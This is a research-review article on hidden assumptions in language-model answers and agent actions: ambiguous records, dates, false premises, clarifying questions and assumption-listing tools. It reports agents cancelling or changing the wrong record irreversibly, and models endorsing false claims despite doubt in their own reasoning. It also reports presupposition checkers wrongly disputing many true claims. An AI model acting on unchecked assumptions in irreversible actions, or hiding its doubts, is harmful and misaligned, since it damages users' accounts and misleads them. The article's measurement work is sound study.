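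The statistics were always accurate because they came from the test problems, so the study does not measure how much harm inaccurate statistics would do. Huang and colleagues recommend assuming when a mistake would do little harm and exploring when it would do a lot. In the game, a mistaken assumption leads to one rejected move, whereas a traveller who wrongly assumes that the 7:40 is running misses the meeting.

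### Agents and the record they cannot see

An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a search or a cancel function, so it can act on an assumption before anyone reads it. "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" presupposes that she has exactly one. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, propose that an agent may act only if, for each claim behind the request, it has seen that the claim is true, asked the user and received an answer that settles the matter, or told the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone.

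They wrote 16 requests of this type and varied what the search returned when two records matched. The action was irreversible, and the agent's instructions described only its role. The table gives the percentage of runs in which agents acted. The "earlier agents" are 36 models from many vendors (35 in the row with the note), and the three newest models have their own columns.

| What the search returned | Earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 sol | GPT-6 astra |
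|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80 | 100 | 96 | 98 |
| One of two, with no sign of the other | 79 | 100 | 93 | 96 |
| One of two, with a note that others may match | 79 | 3 | 14 | 9 |
| One of two, with the limit stated only in the tool's description | 84 | 38 | 81 | 68 |
| One of two, with a count of two | 54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both records | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The earlier agents often acted on the record in view even though the search results gave a count of two. Most could report the number correctly when the researchers asked for it separately, so they had the information but did not use it. The newest models always opened the second record when the count included it, and then never acted.

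Zhao and colleagues prove that no agent could do better in the row with no sign of a second record. Let α₁ be the probability that an agent acts before asking the user anything when one record matches, and α₂ the same probability when two match. An agent's next step depends only on what it has seen so far, so if every search it may run gives the same results in both cases, α₁ = α₂. An instruction to be careful can lower both probabilities, but they remain equal. When the researchers added such an instruction, most agents acted less often, but every agent's rates for one and two records were within 9 points of each other.

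With the count visible, the same instruction cut the earlier agents' rate from 54% to 9%. But it also discouraged agents from acting when only one record matched, and 16 of the 36 then acted in at most a quarter of those runs. Making the action reversible did not lead to much disclosure either. Of the 12 agents that acted in this version despite a count of two, 11 mentioned the other record in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

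### When the user is wrong

Users also state their assumptions, some of which are false. In a second set of 16 requests, the user gave a reason, as in "Delete the folder 'Q3 Drafts'. It is empty." In half the runs, the folder's record showed one item in it. Zhao and colleagues tested 31 of the earlier agents and based their main figures on the 27 that reliably acted when the claim was true.

When the folder contained an item and the user did not say it was empty, these agents deleted the folder (or did the equivalent in the other tasks) in 67% of runs. When the user wrongly said it was empty, the rate fell to 28%. When the folder really was empty, saying so raised the rate from 83% to 95%. Stating the assumption helped the agents tell the safe case from the unsafe one, apparently because it gave them something to compare with the record. The newest models never acted on the false claim.

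A false claim about a different record did not make agents more careful. The researchers added "There is only one flight reservation for Sophia Silva" to the earlier request, although the search returned two. Among the 18 agents that reliably acted on a single match, the rate rose from 65% to 78%. Across all 31 agents it rose by about 7 points, which is within noise. Zhao and colleagues suggest that agents check a claim against the record they are about to change, but trust a claim about any other record unless they can see that record. This explanation fits the averages, but the two sets of requests also differ in subject and wording. In addition, an item in a folder proves that the folder is not empty, while the reservation in view may still be the one the user meant.

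The newest models did not act on the false assumption of "only one" either, but they depend on the tool to reveal the conflict. Zhao and colleagues showed this with tau-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. They added a second customer to each of 87 retail tasks, with the same name and postcode as the person making the request. The benchmark's search returns only the first match. When the first match was the other customer, 13 earlier agents changed the wrong account, or used its payment method, in about a quarter of conversations. Two of the newest models did so in about a fifth of their conversations.

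The researchers then changed the search so that, when two customers matched, it returned no account until the user gave a matching street address. Agents could then no longer change the wrong account if the user was truthful and knew the address. They completed 66.5% of tasks, compared with 66.0% when only one customer matched. It is unclear how often real systems need this fix. In a survey of 418 search tools, Zhao and colleagues found only four that clearly returned just the first match, and three of those belonged to benchmarks.

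## Which date does an answer assume?

An agent can find the right record and still apply it to the wrong date. Any answer about something that changes assumes a date, and four are easy to confuse: the date the question is asked, the date it is about, the model's training cutoff, and the date of any document the model retrieves. All four often lead to the same answer, but in the two examples below each leads to a different one.

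Suppose that on 1 August 2024 someone in Britain is reading about the "mini-budget" of 23 September 2022 and asks a model, "Who is the prime minister?" The model's training text ends in December 2023, and its search returns a news article from August 2022. Or suppose a traveller asks on a Wednesday about the 7:40 train on Friday, when the operator will run a special timetable. The model's training text contains an older timetable, and its search returns one from the summer, when engineering work slowed the line. The walk from the station takes 15 minutes on all of these dates.

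| Date the answer goes by | Prime minister | The 7:40 arrives | Traveller at the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of asking | Keir Starmer | 9:40 | 9:55 |
| Date the question is about | Liz Truss | 9:50 | 10:05 |
| Training cutoff | Rishi Sunak | 9:35 | 9:50 |
| Date of the retrieved document | Boris Johnson | 9:55 | 10:10 |

The traveller needs Friday's timetable, so the right answer is no. The question about the prime minister has two reasonable readings, because "is" points to the day of asking and the topic points to 2022.

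The temporal scope of an answer is the date or period for which it should hold. The question sets this scope, and a question that names no date is normally about the day it is asked. That day also determines which date "Friday" refers to. The training cutoff and the date of a source document only show how old the model's information is, so an answer goes wrong when it uses either in place of the scope the question sets. If someone asks who the UK prime minister is, answering "Rishi Sunak, as of December 2023" instead of just "Rishi Sunak" lets the reader notice this error.

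### Early attempts to set the date

In *SituatedQA*, Zhang and Choi (2021) asked annotators whether the answers to questions in existing test collections depended on when or where the questions were asked. In NQ-Open, a collection of questions that people had typed into Google, about 16.5% did. For example, the answer to "When was the last time states were created?" is 1959 in the United States and 1 October 1996 in Nigeria. The wording of a question often doesn't show that its answer depends on such context. A model can't tell that an answer about the capital of Kazakhstan needs a date unless it knows enough of the country's history to know that the capital has changed.

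A system that looks things up can be out of date even when its sources are current. Zhang and Choi gave such a system a copy of Wikipedia from February 2021. It was still about 15 percentage points less accurate on questions whose answers had changed since its training questions were collected than on questions whose answers had stayed the same.

Models that answer from memory may also give answers that are older than their training cutoff. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) collected 20,148 questions that each had at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2's training text ended in September 2022, but its answers fitted 2019 best. The researchers suspected that the training text held too little about the most recent years. Adding "as of" and a year to each question, along with some dated examples, improved the answers. Fine-tuning, or further training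 on selected examples, worked better. It raised the score for 2022 by up to 62%, and a model fine-tuned to 2010 scored 2.8 times as high for that year as the original.

In one version, the researchers also trained the model to begin by giving the year its knowledge came from. This makes the assumed date explicit, though a stated date can be wrong even when the answer is right. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) checked both answers and their stated dates in *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs*. One model correctly named the current monarch of Sweden but gave the wrong date for the start of his reign. Across eight models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, a correct answer came with a wrong date in 21.7% of cases on average. All eight models are now old, so the figure is better treated as a reason to check such dates than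 as an estimate for current models.

### Telling a model what year it is

The simplest way to tell a model the current date is to put it in the system prompt. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* that this can change the year a model reports without changing the year its verb tenses imply. To measure the implied year, they gave models openings such as "In 1960 there" and compared the probabilities of past forms ("was", "were") with those of present and future forms ("is", "are", "will"). They took the implied year to be the first for which the present and future forms were more likely. In 13 models without instruction training, this year was on average within 0.85 years of the training cutoff.

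The researchers then told a small model, OLMo 2 1B, that the current year was a year between 1900 and 2250. When asked for the year, a version they had trained to use system prompts gave the one in the prompt for 94.6% of the 351 target years. Its verb tenses matched the target year for only 1.7% of them, and the year those tenses implied stayed between 2019 and 2030. Larger models had the same problem to varying degrees. Qwen3.5-27B always reported the year in the prompt, but its tenses matched that year for only 53.3% of target years. Neither fine-tuning on text with shifted years nor editing the network's numbers directly reliably changed both the reported year and the tenses.

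These figures make the problem look worse than it would be in everyday use, because no chat service will tell its model that the year is 1900 or 2250. When the researchers told the small model that it was 2029, its tenses did match that year. They did not test whether a model with the wrong implied year gives wrong answers about prime ministers or trains. The study does establish that asking a model for the date is a poor check on whether the date has taken effect throughout.

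A date in the system prompt can also change answers that have nothing to do with time. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) gave nine models standard test questions and changed only the date, using every day of 2024. A model's accuracy differed between its best and worst dates by up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and up to 14 on school mathematics. They also tested GPT-5.1 on seven consecutive days and found that its accuracy varied by up to 4 points, although repeating the test on the same day always gave the same score.

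Comparing the best and worst days of a whole year exaggerates the typical effect. For Llama 3.1 8B on one multiple-choice test, the standard deviation across dates was 0.78% of the average accuracy. Changing the number of requests processed together gave 0.61%, and rewording the system prompt gave 0.78%. No date was consistently better than another across models or tests. The date therefore seems to act here as a small change in the text rather than as information about time. This makes it harder to learn what an answer depends on by changing the date, since even the answer to an arithmetic problem may change.

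Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues advise people who run such tests to remove the date where they can, or else fix it and report it. That is sensible for a mathematics test, but the traveller's question needs the date.

### Staying in a past period

People often name a date once and then rely on it for several questions. After asking who was prime minister in September 2022, someone may then ask "And who was chancellor?" without repeating the date. Atri, Johnson and Hartvigsen (2026), in *Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models*, tested whether models keep using the earlier date. Their test, ChronoScope, contains about 1.47 million short chains of questions generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The first question in each chain gives a date, and many of the later ones leave it out.

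Each model answered the chains of questions in three ways, seeing the earlier questions with correct answers, the earlier questions with its own answers, or only the current question. Where the historical answer differed from the present-day one, giving the present-day answer counted as drift. GPT-4 drifted in 16% of these cases when it saw correct earlier answers, 22% when it saw its own, and 29% when it saw only the current question. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash were 20%, 25% and 33%.

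When a model sees a follow-up such as "Who was chancellor?" without the earlier questions, a present-day answer is often reasonable, because nothing in the follow-up points to 2022. But even a conversation with an explicit date and correct answers removed less than half of GPT-4's drift. Atri and colleagues report that models do well when each question repeats the date, so a user can correct this assumption by including the date every time.

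They also call drift the dominant error, but their results support this only weakly. When the earlier answers were correct, the six open models they tested drifted in 2% to 8% of cases, yet the models answered at most 31% of all questions correctly. Many of the errors must have had other causes, such as the model not knowing the fact. Some follow-ups may also have more than one reasonable reading. In the paper's example, someone asks who Apple's chief executive was in 1998 and then what products that person oversaw. Steve Jobs ran the company until 2011, so an answer that includes the iPhone is not obviously wrong. The test included no models released in 2026, so it doesn't show how far those models drift.

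### The date on a document

A retrieved web page has a revision date, when someone last changed the text, and a collection date, when a search tool fetched it. If the tool fetched the current timetable yesterday and the old summer timetable this morning, the older text has the later collection date.

*Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether collection dates mislead models. The researchers gave each model two revisions of a Wikipedia page, both with their revision dates. In one example, the August 2024 revision lists the ice hockey player Jordan Harris with the Columbus Blue Jackets, and the July 2025 revision lists him with the Boston Bruins. The question was which team he played for on 16 July 2025. One revision had 16 July 2025 as its collection date and the other had 17 July, and the researchers swapped these dates between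 the revisions.

On 595 pages, swapping collection dates so that the older revision had the one that matched the question made five open models 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points less accurate. The swap should have made no difference, because it changed neither the texts nor their revision dates. Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy fell from 77.1% to 28.3%, mostly because it gave the outdated answer. On a separate set of 128 pages, accuracy still fell by 37.9 to 50.8 points with an instruction to ignore collection dates. The losses were even larger with invented records, so the models were not simply relying on remembered facts.

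The problem seems limited to certain dates and models. Swapping collection dates that lay months after the question lowered scores by at most 6.2 points. When Qwen3.5-35B wrote out its reasoning before answering, its loss fell from 30.1 points to 11.1. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 lost no more than 2.3 points on the 128 Wikipedia pages, but both always reason before answering, so their small losses may be due to the reasoning or to something else about these models. The researchers assigned the dates themselves, so the study does not measure how often real search tools produce such misleading pairs.

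A program can avoid much of the confusion by choosing which revision to give the model. Oh and colleagues used a program to select the latest revision dated on or before the day in question. For questions about the earlier date, this raised accuracy by 15.0 to 30.9 points compared with giving the model both revisions without collection dates. But the program needs the date the question is about, and it may discard a later correction to the page.

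### When time passes between messages

The date of asking can also change during a conversation. If the traveller plans Friday's journey on Wednesday and returns to the same conversation on Saturday, the earlier messages still describe the train as upcoming.

In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) created conversations of this kind in Chinese, about events such as medical check-ups and visa interviews. The user returned before the event, or 30 or 120 days after it, and asked how to spend the evening. The record did not show whether the user had attended. When the prompt gave no date, the four models with visible reasoning called a clock tool in 157 of 168 cases. A fifth model, without visible reasoning, called it in 1 of 42 cases.

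After the event had passed, models that had called the clock still treated it as upcoming in 42 of 92 scored replies. The models differed widely. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made this mistake in 20 of 24 replies, and its successor, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, made it in none of 21. Models usually made the mistake after noting in their reasoning that the date had passed. Across several ways of supplying the time, this happened in 116 of the 120 replies with visible reasoning that treated a past event as upcoming.

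Stating the current date in the user's message cut the number of such mistakes from 71 to 28 in 118 matched cases. A note that also gave the event's date and said that it had passed cut them from 73 to none in 123 matched cases. But 102 of the 189 scored replies with this note used words associated with having completed the event, even though the user may have missed it, as with a check-up. That count overstates the problem because it includes hedged wording, but some replies apparently replaced the assumption that the event was ahead with the assumption that it had taken place.

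The stakes are higher when advice is safe only before or after a certain time. In an example from *Before You Continue* (2026), a patient is due to have a tooth out under sedation at 11:30 and has learned from the model that clear fluids are allowed only until two hours before arrival. At 10:05 the patient asks whether to drink a bottle of water in big gulps or steady sips. Kimi K3 recommended steady sips, although the patient should have stopped drinking 35 minutes earlier.

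The researchers tested 13 models on thousands of such messages, covering medicines, food, glue and travel deadlines. On average, the models caught 30.5% of violations, meaning they pointed out the timing problem and changed their advice. Claude Opus 5 caught 84.9%, and no other model reached 50%. Opus 5 also raised the most false alarms, in 7% of cases where the action was allowed, compared with an average of about 2%. These rates are approximate because other language models did most of the scoring and agreed only moderately with a human annotator on the main set.

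The researchers posed 33 scenarios in several forms. When asked directly for the elapsed time, the models answered correctly in 364 of 428 cases. In 226 of those 364 cases (62.1%), the same model missed the violation when the user asked an ordinary question, so arithmetic was not the main obstacle. Adding the current time and the elapsed time to the system prompt corrected 131 of 286 misses (45.8%), but only about a fifth in a larger set of matched cases.

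The form of the time information mattered too. In matched cases, models caught 36.1% of violations when every message had a timestamp, but 18.6% when the models were given only the current time and the time of the earlier event, although both versions contain enough information to work out how long ago the event was. When the conversation contained no times, the models' replies included a question about timing in only 3.7% of the cases that needed one.

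Su and colleagues' note may have worked so much better than the one in *Before You Continue* because it stated the conclusion, that the event's date had passed. The other note gave only the elapsed time, so the model still had to remember the rule, compare the time with it, and connect the result to a question about gulps and sips. With a stated date or a clock tool, a model can know what day it is, but many models then fail to use the date. They also can't learn from the clock that a follow-up question is still about 2022, or which of two documents was current.

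Software can do more of the comparison when it has structured data. A booking system that stores the traveller's journey date can add "this train ran yesterday" to the prompt on Saturday. It can't do the same for a time limit that appears only in the text of an earlier message, unless something first recognises it as a limit.

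## How often do models say what they assumed?

When a question leaves out something the answer depends on, a model can ask for it, state an assumption and answer, or answer as if nothing were missing. If the traveller says "Friday" on a Wednesday, the model can ask "This Friday or next?", reply "Yes, assuming you mean this Friday", or just say yes. Asking delays the answer. If the model states its assumption instead, the traveller gets an answer straight away and can correct the assumption. A bare yes is the quickest to read, but if the model assumed the wrong Friday, the traveller may not find out until they get to the station.

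### Agents that write research reports

A deep research agent is a language model that searches the web in many steps and writes a long report, usually with citations. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested what such agents do with incomplete requests. To learn what people leave out, they collected two weeks of queries from three junior researchers, who reworded each query until they got a satisfactory report. In 176 of 203 cases, the last version included information missing from the first. Of these 176 first versions, 45% lacked a limit on scope (such as a period, place or population), 37% lacked a technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer (such as which criteria to compare).

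The team then removed the same kinds of detail from complete queries in three benchmarks, which produced 1,922 incomplete versions. In 886 of these, they removed every kind of detail the original contained. The agents received no hint that anything was missing. Another model sorted the responses by type, and its labels closely matched human ones on a sample of 192. The table shows the percentage of responses of each type for the 886 queries.

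| Agent | Benchmark | Asked | Stated an assumption | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | ResearchQA | 0.2 | 12.6 | 87.2 |
| DR Tulu | ScholarQA-Bench | 1.0 | 12.9 | 86.1 |
| DR Tulu | DeepResearch Bench | 1.0 | 51.0 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | ResearchQA | 18.1 | 7.6 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | ScholarQA-Bench | 12.9 | 13.9 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | DeepResearch Bench | 12.6 | 32.6 | 54.7 |
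| Tongyi DeepResearch | ResearchQA | 1.2 | 6.0 | 92.8 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | ScholarQA-Bench | 0.5 | 15.5 | 84.0 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | DeepResearch Bench | 2.0 | 18.0 | 80.0 |

In every row but one, most responses gave no sign that anything was missing. The results depended on the benchmark as well as the agent. DR Tulu's responses included a stated assumption about four times as often on DeepResearch Bench as on the other two benchmarks. They hardly ever included a question, but DR Tulu isn't built for multi-turn conversations, so a question would have been of little use.

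A judge model scored each report on how well it covered the complete query. On the barest queries, average scores fell by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and benchmark. The citations supported the reports' claims about as often as before, but the reports answered a different question. One query was about using tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of tonsils, DR Tulu wrote largely about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. The agents could not see the details on which the judge scored them, so these losses measure the effect of the missing information rather than the quality of the agents' reasoning.

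In three of the four types of incomplete query, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports that showed no awareness of a gap. The statement itself may not be the cause. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice a gap mainly when it is serious, and overlook it when the likely meaning is easy to guess. Separating the effect of stating an assumption from the effect of a serious gap would require comparing reports on the same query with and without a stated assumption. The score also doesn't measure whether a report helps the reader spot a wrong guess.

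### Assumptions behind a risk score

A request can name its subject precisely and still rest on assumptions that few users would think of. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write programs that predict risk from past records in child welfare, healthcare and employment.

In the child welfare task, hotline workers decide whether a call about a child warrants an investigation. They need to know how likely it is that someone will report the child again if they do not investigate. But the records also include families who received help after an investigation, and some of these had no second report because the help worked. A program trained on all the records may therefore rate similar children as safe. One remedy is to train it only on the cases that workers did not investigate. Let *X* be the recorded facts about a case,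 *T* be 1 if workers investigated and 0 if they did not, *Y* be the recorded outcome, and *Y*(0) be the outcome without an investigation. The remedy relies on the equation

E[*Y*(0) | *X*] = E[*Y* | *X*, *T* = 0]

The left side is the average outcome that cases with facts *X* would have without an investigation. The right side is the average recorded outcome of the cases with those facts that workers did not investigate. The two are equal only under certain assumptions:

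- **Consistency and no interference.** The recorded outcome of an uninvestigated case is the outcome it would have without an investigation, and investigating one family does not affect another.
- **Conditional ignorability.** Among cases with the same recorded facts, the decision to investigate was unrelated to how the case would have turned out without an investigation. This fails if workers investigated when the caller sounded frightened and the data have no column for that. The uninvestigated cases would then be the safer ones, and the program would underestimate the risk.
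- **Overlap.** Workers left some cases of every kind uninvestigated. If they always investigated children with three previous removals from home, the records can't show what happens to such children without an investigation.

One version of the prompt told the models to train only on the cases without an intervention and explained why, but did not mention these assumptions. The first six models gave 534 responses that followed the method correctly, and only 13 of these (2.4%) named at least one assumption. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote nine of the 13 and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the other four. Five newer models named at least one in 95 of 450 responses (21.1%), but the rate varied widely. The table shows how many of the newer models' responses named an assumption, out of 30 in each cell.

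| Model | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 14 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 8 | 14 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The method needs the same assumptions in all three settings, yet Opus 5.5 named at least one almost every time in child welfare and rarely in healthcare. A model that states its assumptions on one subject may therefore not do so as often on another. The scoring was also lenient, because a response counted if it named a single assumption, even without discussing whether it was plausible.

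The wording of the request mattered even more, and the models named assumptions far more often when they had to choose the method themselves. The prompt that left this choice to them described how an intervention might change outcomes, and it did not mention the assumptions either. Zhang and Coston's counts for the newer models add up to 309 responses that named an assumption, out of the 431 they could score this way (72%). Leaving out the assumptions is partly defensible when the user has prescribed the method, since that user may well know what it requires, but someone who copied the instruction from a colleague may not know and gets no warning.

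Models can also disclose a problem instead of fixing it. When the prompt gave no guidance, 80% of the newer models' child welfare responses mentioned that past interventions distort the records, but only 23% of the programs corrected for this distortion. Many of the uncorrected responses did at least include a warning that their predictions did not show what would happen without an intervention.

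### What missing context costs

The losses in the research reports came from details that Wen and colleagues had deliberately removed. Exam questions can be unclear as originally written. In *Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context*, Majurski and Matuszek (2026) tried to measure how much this lowers models' scores. They paired each question with a background passage and had a model remove the answer from it. A second model used the remaining text to rewrite the question more clearly. A judge model then discarded rewrites that had drifted from the original or gave away more of the answer. The models under test received only the rewritten question.

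One original question was what kind of lasers use zinc sulfide crystals. "Kind" could refer to the laser's design, its power or its purpose. The rewritten question was which part of the electromagnetic spectrum such lasers generally operate in.

On chemistry and biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions, rewriting the questions raised gpt-5-mini's accuracy from 13.9% to 37.2%. Across all the models and question sets, the average gain was 13 percentage points. If clearer wording explains the whole gain on the exam, then unclear wording alone had kept gpt-5-mini from correctly answering another 23% of the questions.

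That is probably too generous, because the rewriting model was also given the correct answer and could steer the wording towards the reading the examiner intended. The check for giveaways relied on another model's judgement. On the Humanity's Last Exam questions, rewriting did not consistently beat supplying the background alongside the original question, so some of the gain there may come from the extra information rather than the clearer wording.

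The gain disappeared when the model under test had to rewrite the question itself and answer it in the same reply. Majurski and Matuszek conclude that rewriting and answering should be separate steps. But the separate rewriter could see the correct answer and the model under test presumably couldn't, which could explain some or all of the loss. In ordinary use, no rewriter has the answer key, and only the user knows which reading is right.

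### When the question brings a false assumption

Sometimes the assumption comes from the user's question and is false. In 2023, Najoung Kim and three colleagues published (QA)², a dataset of questions people had typed into a search engine, some of which contain false assumptions. It tests whether a model corrects a false assumption or answers as if it were true.

Models still often go along with false claims. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) turned each of about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into five requests, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article supporting the claim with citations. Six models that reasoned before answering failed to dispute between 26% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 42% (GPT-OSS 20B) of the false claims. For the most insistent requests, the failure rate rose to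 between 37% and 70%. Turning reasoning on improved overall accuracy by only about 2 to 11 percentage points.

These averages mix different tasks, including neutral questions, which presuppose nothing, and requests for one-sided articles, where the model may just be doing what the user asked. The tests also date from December 2025. The researchers closely read 240 replies that supported false claims, and these are more relevant to disclosure. In 57% of them, the model supported the claim even though its written reasoning expressed uncertainty.

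Small models can differ widely in how often they make up answers to questions with false premises. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) found that a model that runs on the user's own device did so for 69.1% of 110 such questions. The rate was 42.7 percentage points lower for Gemma and 56.4 points lower for Llama, both comparable small models. The on-device model wrongly declined only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions.

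One remedy is to have a model extract each presupposition and check it before answering, but Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found that the methods that caught more false presuppositions tended to reject more true ones too. With web search, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 93.7% of the false presuppositions and 23.7% of the true ones in a set of artificial questions. For questions about cancer, it rejected 96% of the false presuppositions and 69% of the true ones.

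False presuppositions are also less common in real use than in most tests. The researchers labelled 100 questions from real conversations with chatbots and found a false presupposition in about 13. Suppose 1,000 questions each contain one presupposition, and 130 of those presuppositions are false. If the checker performed as it did on the artificial questions, it would catch about 122 of the false ones and wrongly dispute about 206 of the 870 true ones, so most of its objections would be mistaken.

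Wang and colleagues calculate that when 13% of questions have a false presupposition, models do best by answering without checking for one. They count a needless correction as equal to a missed one. That seems reasonable for trivia, but someone with a false belief about cancer treatment has more to lose from a missed correction. They also expect false presuppositions to be more common in medicine and law, where ordinary users know less. An agent that can delete or cancel things has a further reason to check, because it may act on the user's mistake.

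### Asking or stating

Models could ask clarifying questions more often than they do. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 questions, 575 of which human annotators had marked as ambiguous. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models recognised the ambiguous ones fairly well, often 60% to 80% of them. When simply told to answer, even the models that asked most often sought clarification on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Models asked even less when they were given relevant passages.

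The same study also gives reasons not to ask freely. Most of the models labelled many clear questions as ambiguous, so a model that asked whenever it suspected ambiguity would often ask needlessly. Its questions might also miss what matters, because when models explained why a question was ambiguous, they pointed to names shared by several people or things more often than humans did, and to scope less often. GPT-5.4 showed a similar bias as a research agent. On ResearchQA, it asked for clarification in 9.5% of runs when a technical term was missing but only 1.7% when the scope was missing, although its average score was about equally low in both cases.

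*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) looked at dialogues in which an "architect" gives a partner instructions such as "that but on the other side". Human partners rarely asked what an ambiguous phrase meant and usually acted on a guess. Models asked more readily in some of these cases. Leaving ambiguities unresolved could lead to wasted actions and later questions.

None of these studies measured how much a clarifying question bothers the user. Garfinkel's students irritated people by asking them to explain remarks that were already clear, but a necessary question may be much more welcome.

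Asking a clarifying question helps most on long tasks. Someone who reads a research report before discovering that it covers the wrong population has to work out what went wrong, reword the request and wait for another report. Suppose this wastes 30 minutes and answering a question takes one minute. Asking then saves time on average if the probability that the agent guesses wrong is above 1/30, or about 3%. For the traveller's question about Friday, correcting a stated assumption takes about as long as answering a question, so the model may as well state its assumption and give the answer.

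Asking the user works only if they have the missing information. The traveller knows which Friday they mean but not whether the train will be late, so a question about delays would not help. A junior researcher who left out a technical term may not know it. The agent can offer two or three possible meanings, or look the term up and say which term it used.

A stated assumption is useful only if the user can read it in time to object, so an agent should ask before doing anything irreversible, such as cancelling a flight.

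## How can a model be made to list its assumptions?

The simplest method is to ask the model to list its assumptions with every answer. In the blog post *assumptions_made*, Thacker (2024) gives the example of an AI agent that is asked, "Make us dinner reservations at Malone's next Friday." The agent has to assume which branch of the restaurant the user means, whether the children are coming, and what time the family eats. Thacker proposes that the model report such assumptions in a standard field called `assumptions_made`. The user could then correct them, and an agent that receives work from another agent could see what that agent assumed.

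For the traveller's question about the 7:40, the output might look like this:

```
{
  "answer": "Yes",
  "assumptions_made": [
    "The 7:40 runs on Friday",
    "The meeting is near the station"
  ]
}
```

This list is not linked to the answer. It leaves out the ten-minute margin for delay, and the traveller has no way of noticing. If the traveller changes "near the station" to "a 20-minute walk from the station", the "Yes" stays the same until someone sends the question again. The list also cannot have influenced the "Yes", because a model writes its text from beginning to end and the list comes after. Putting the list first would make that influence possible. Thacker did not test the idea, and the suggested instruction requires only "some assumptions", so a model can satisfy it with trivial ones.

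Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) tested asking models directly for their assumptions in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, but only for assumptions about the user. They asked models for three guesses about the person who wrote a message, each with a probability. When someone asked about the deadline for an MPhil in Hong Kong, a small Qwen model assigned 0.6 to a student or someone helping one, 0.3 to an educational adviser and 0.1 to a person with a general interest.

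The researchers tested whether people found such guesses sensible by having models rank ten guesses for each of 90 messages. Annotators then chose the best of the guesses ranked first, fifth and tenth. They chose the top-ranked guess more than 40% of the time for every model, compared with 33% expected by chance, but the difference was statistically significant only for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They rated GPT-4o's guesses 4.3 out of 5 for accuracy on average. Models can therefore list plausible assumptions for prose questions, at least on this subject, but a plausible guess about the user may not be the assumption the model used to produce its answer.

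In another version, the models scored nine fixed items from 0 to 1, such as whether the user wanted information or emotional support. Fixed items make answers easy to compare, but they cover only what the designer thought of. For example, a form for train questions with fields for the date, the delay and the walk would leave out the assumption that there is no strike.

### AssumptionMiner

Wu's AssumptionMiner links each assumption to a part of the output, which is possible because the output is a computer program. The main example is a request for a login system that checks a user's credentials and returns a session token, which identifies the user after login. A typical model-written program settles at least five matters that the request leaves open. For example, its tokens never expire, it keeps session records only in memory, and it stores passwords as MD5 hashes.

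A hash is a scrambled version of a password from which nobody should be able to recover the original. MD5 is an old hashing method with known weaknesses, and bcrypt is safer. A program that uses MD5 still lets the right people log in, so it can pass its tests without anyone noticing the choice.

AssumptionMiner gives a language model the original request and the finished code. The prompt tells the model to list every design decision in the code that the request did not require, and to name at least one realistic alternative to each. The model returns a record for each decision with these fields:

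- **Category:** input validation, data format, error policy, persistence (how the program stores data), performance or security.
- **Description:** the assumption in plain words, such as "Passwords are hashed with MD5".
- **Alternatives:** other choices that would also have met the request, such as bcrypt.
- **Rationale:** why the model that wrote the code made this choice.
- **Confidence and severity:** a number from 0 to 1, and a rating of low, medium or high.

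Wu says a single step produces both the code and the records, but the published prompt takes finished code as input. The rationale is therefore a guess made by reading the code afterwards. The description can be checked, because anyone can see whether the code uses MD5.

A separate program then adds the lines of code that the assumption governs. It takes keywords from the description and the alternatives, and searches for them in the kinds of code that suit the assumption's category, such as exception-handling statements for an error policy. It then uses the code's syntax to narrow each match to a small region. This method found the right region for 56.9% of the 109 assumptions with human-checked line numbers. A region counted as right if the lines it shared with the human-checked region made up at least half of the distinct lines across the two. Plain keyword matching did slightly better,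 at 60.6%, though its regions fitted less tightly on average. When a language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, chose the lines, the figure rose to 64.2%.

The developer sees each record as a card beside the code and can edit the description or pick an alternative. If the developer changes MD5 to bcrypt, a model receives the old and new descriptions, the linked lines, and up to five lines on either side. The model rewrites that region and the program inserts the new lines, leaving the code for sessions and storage unchanged.

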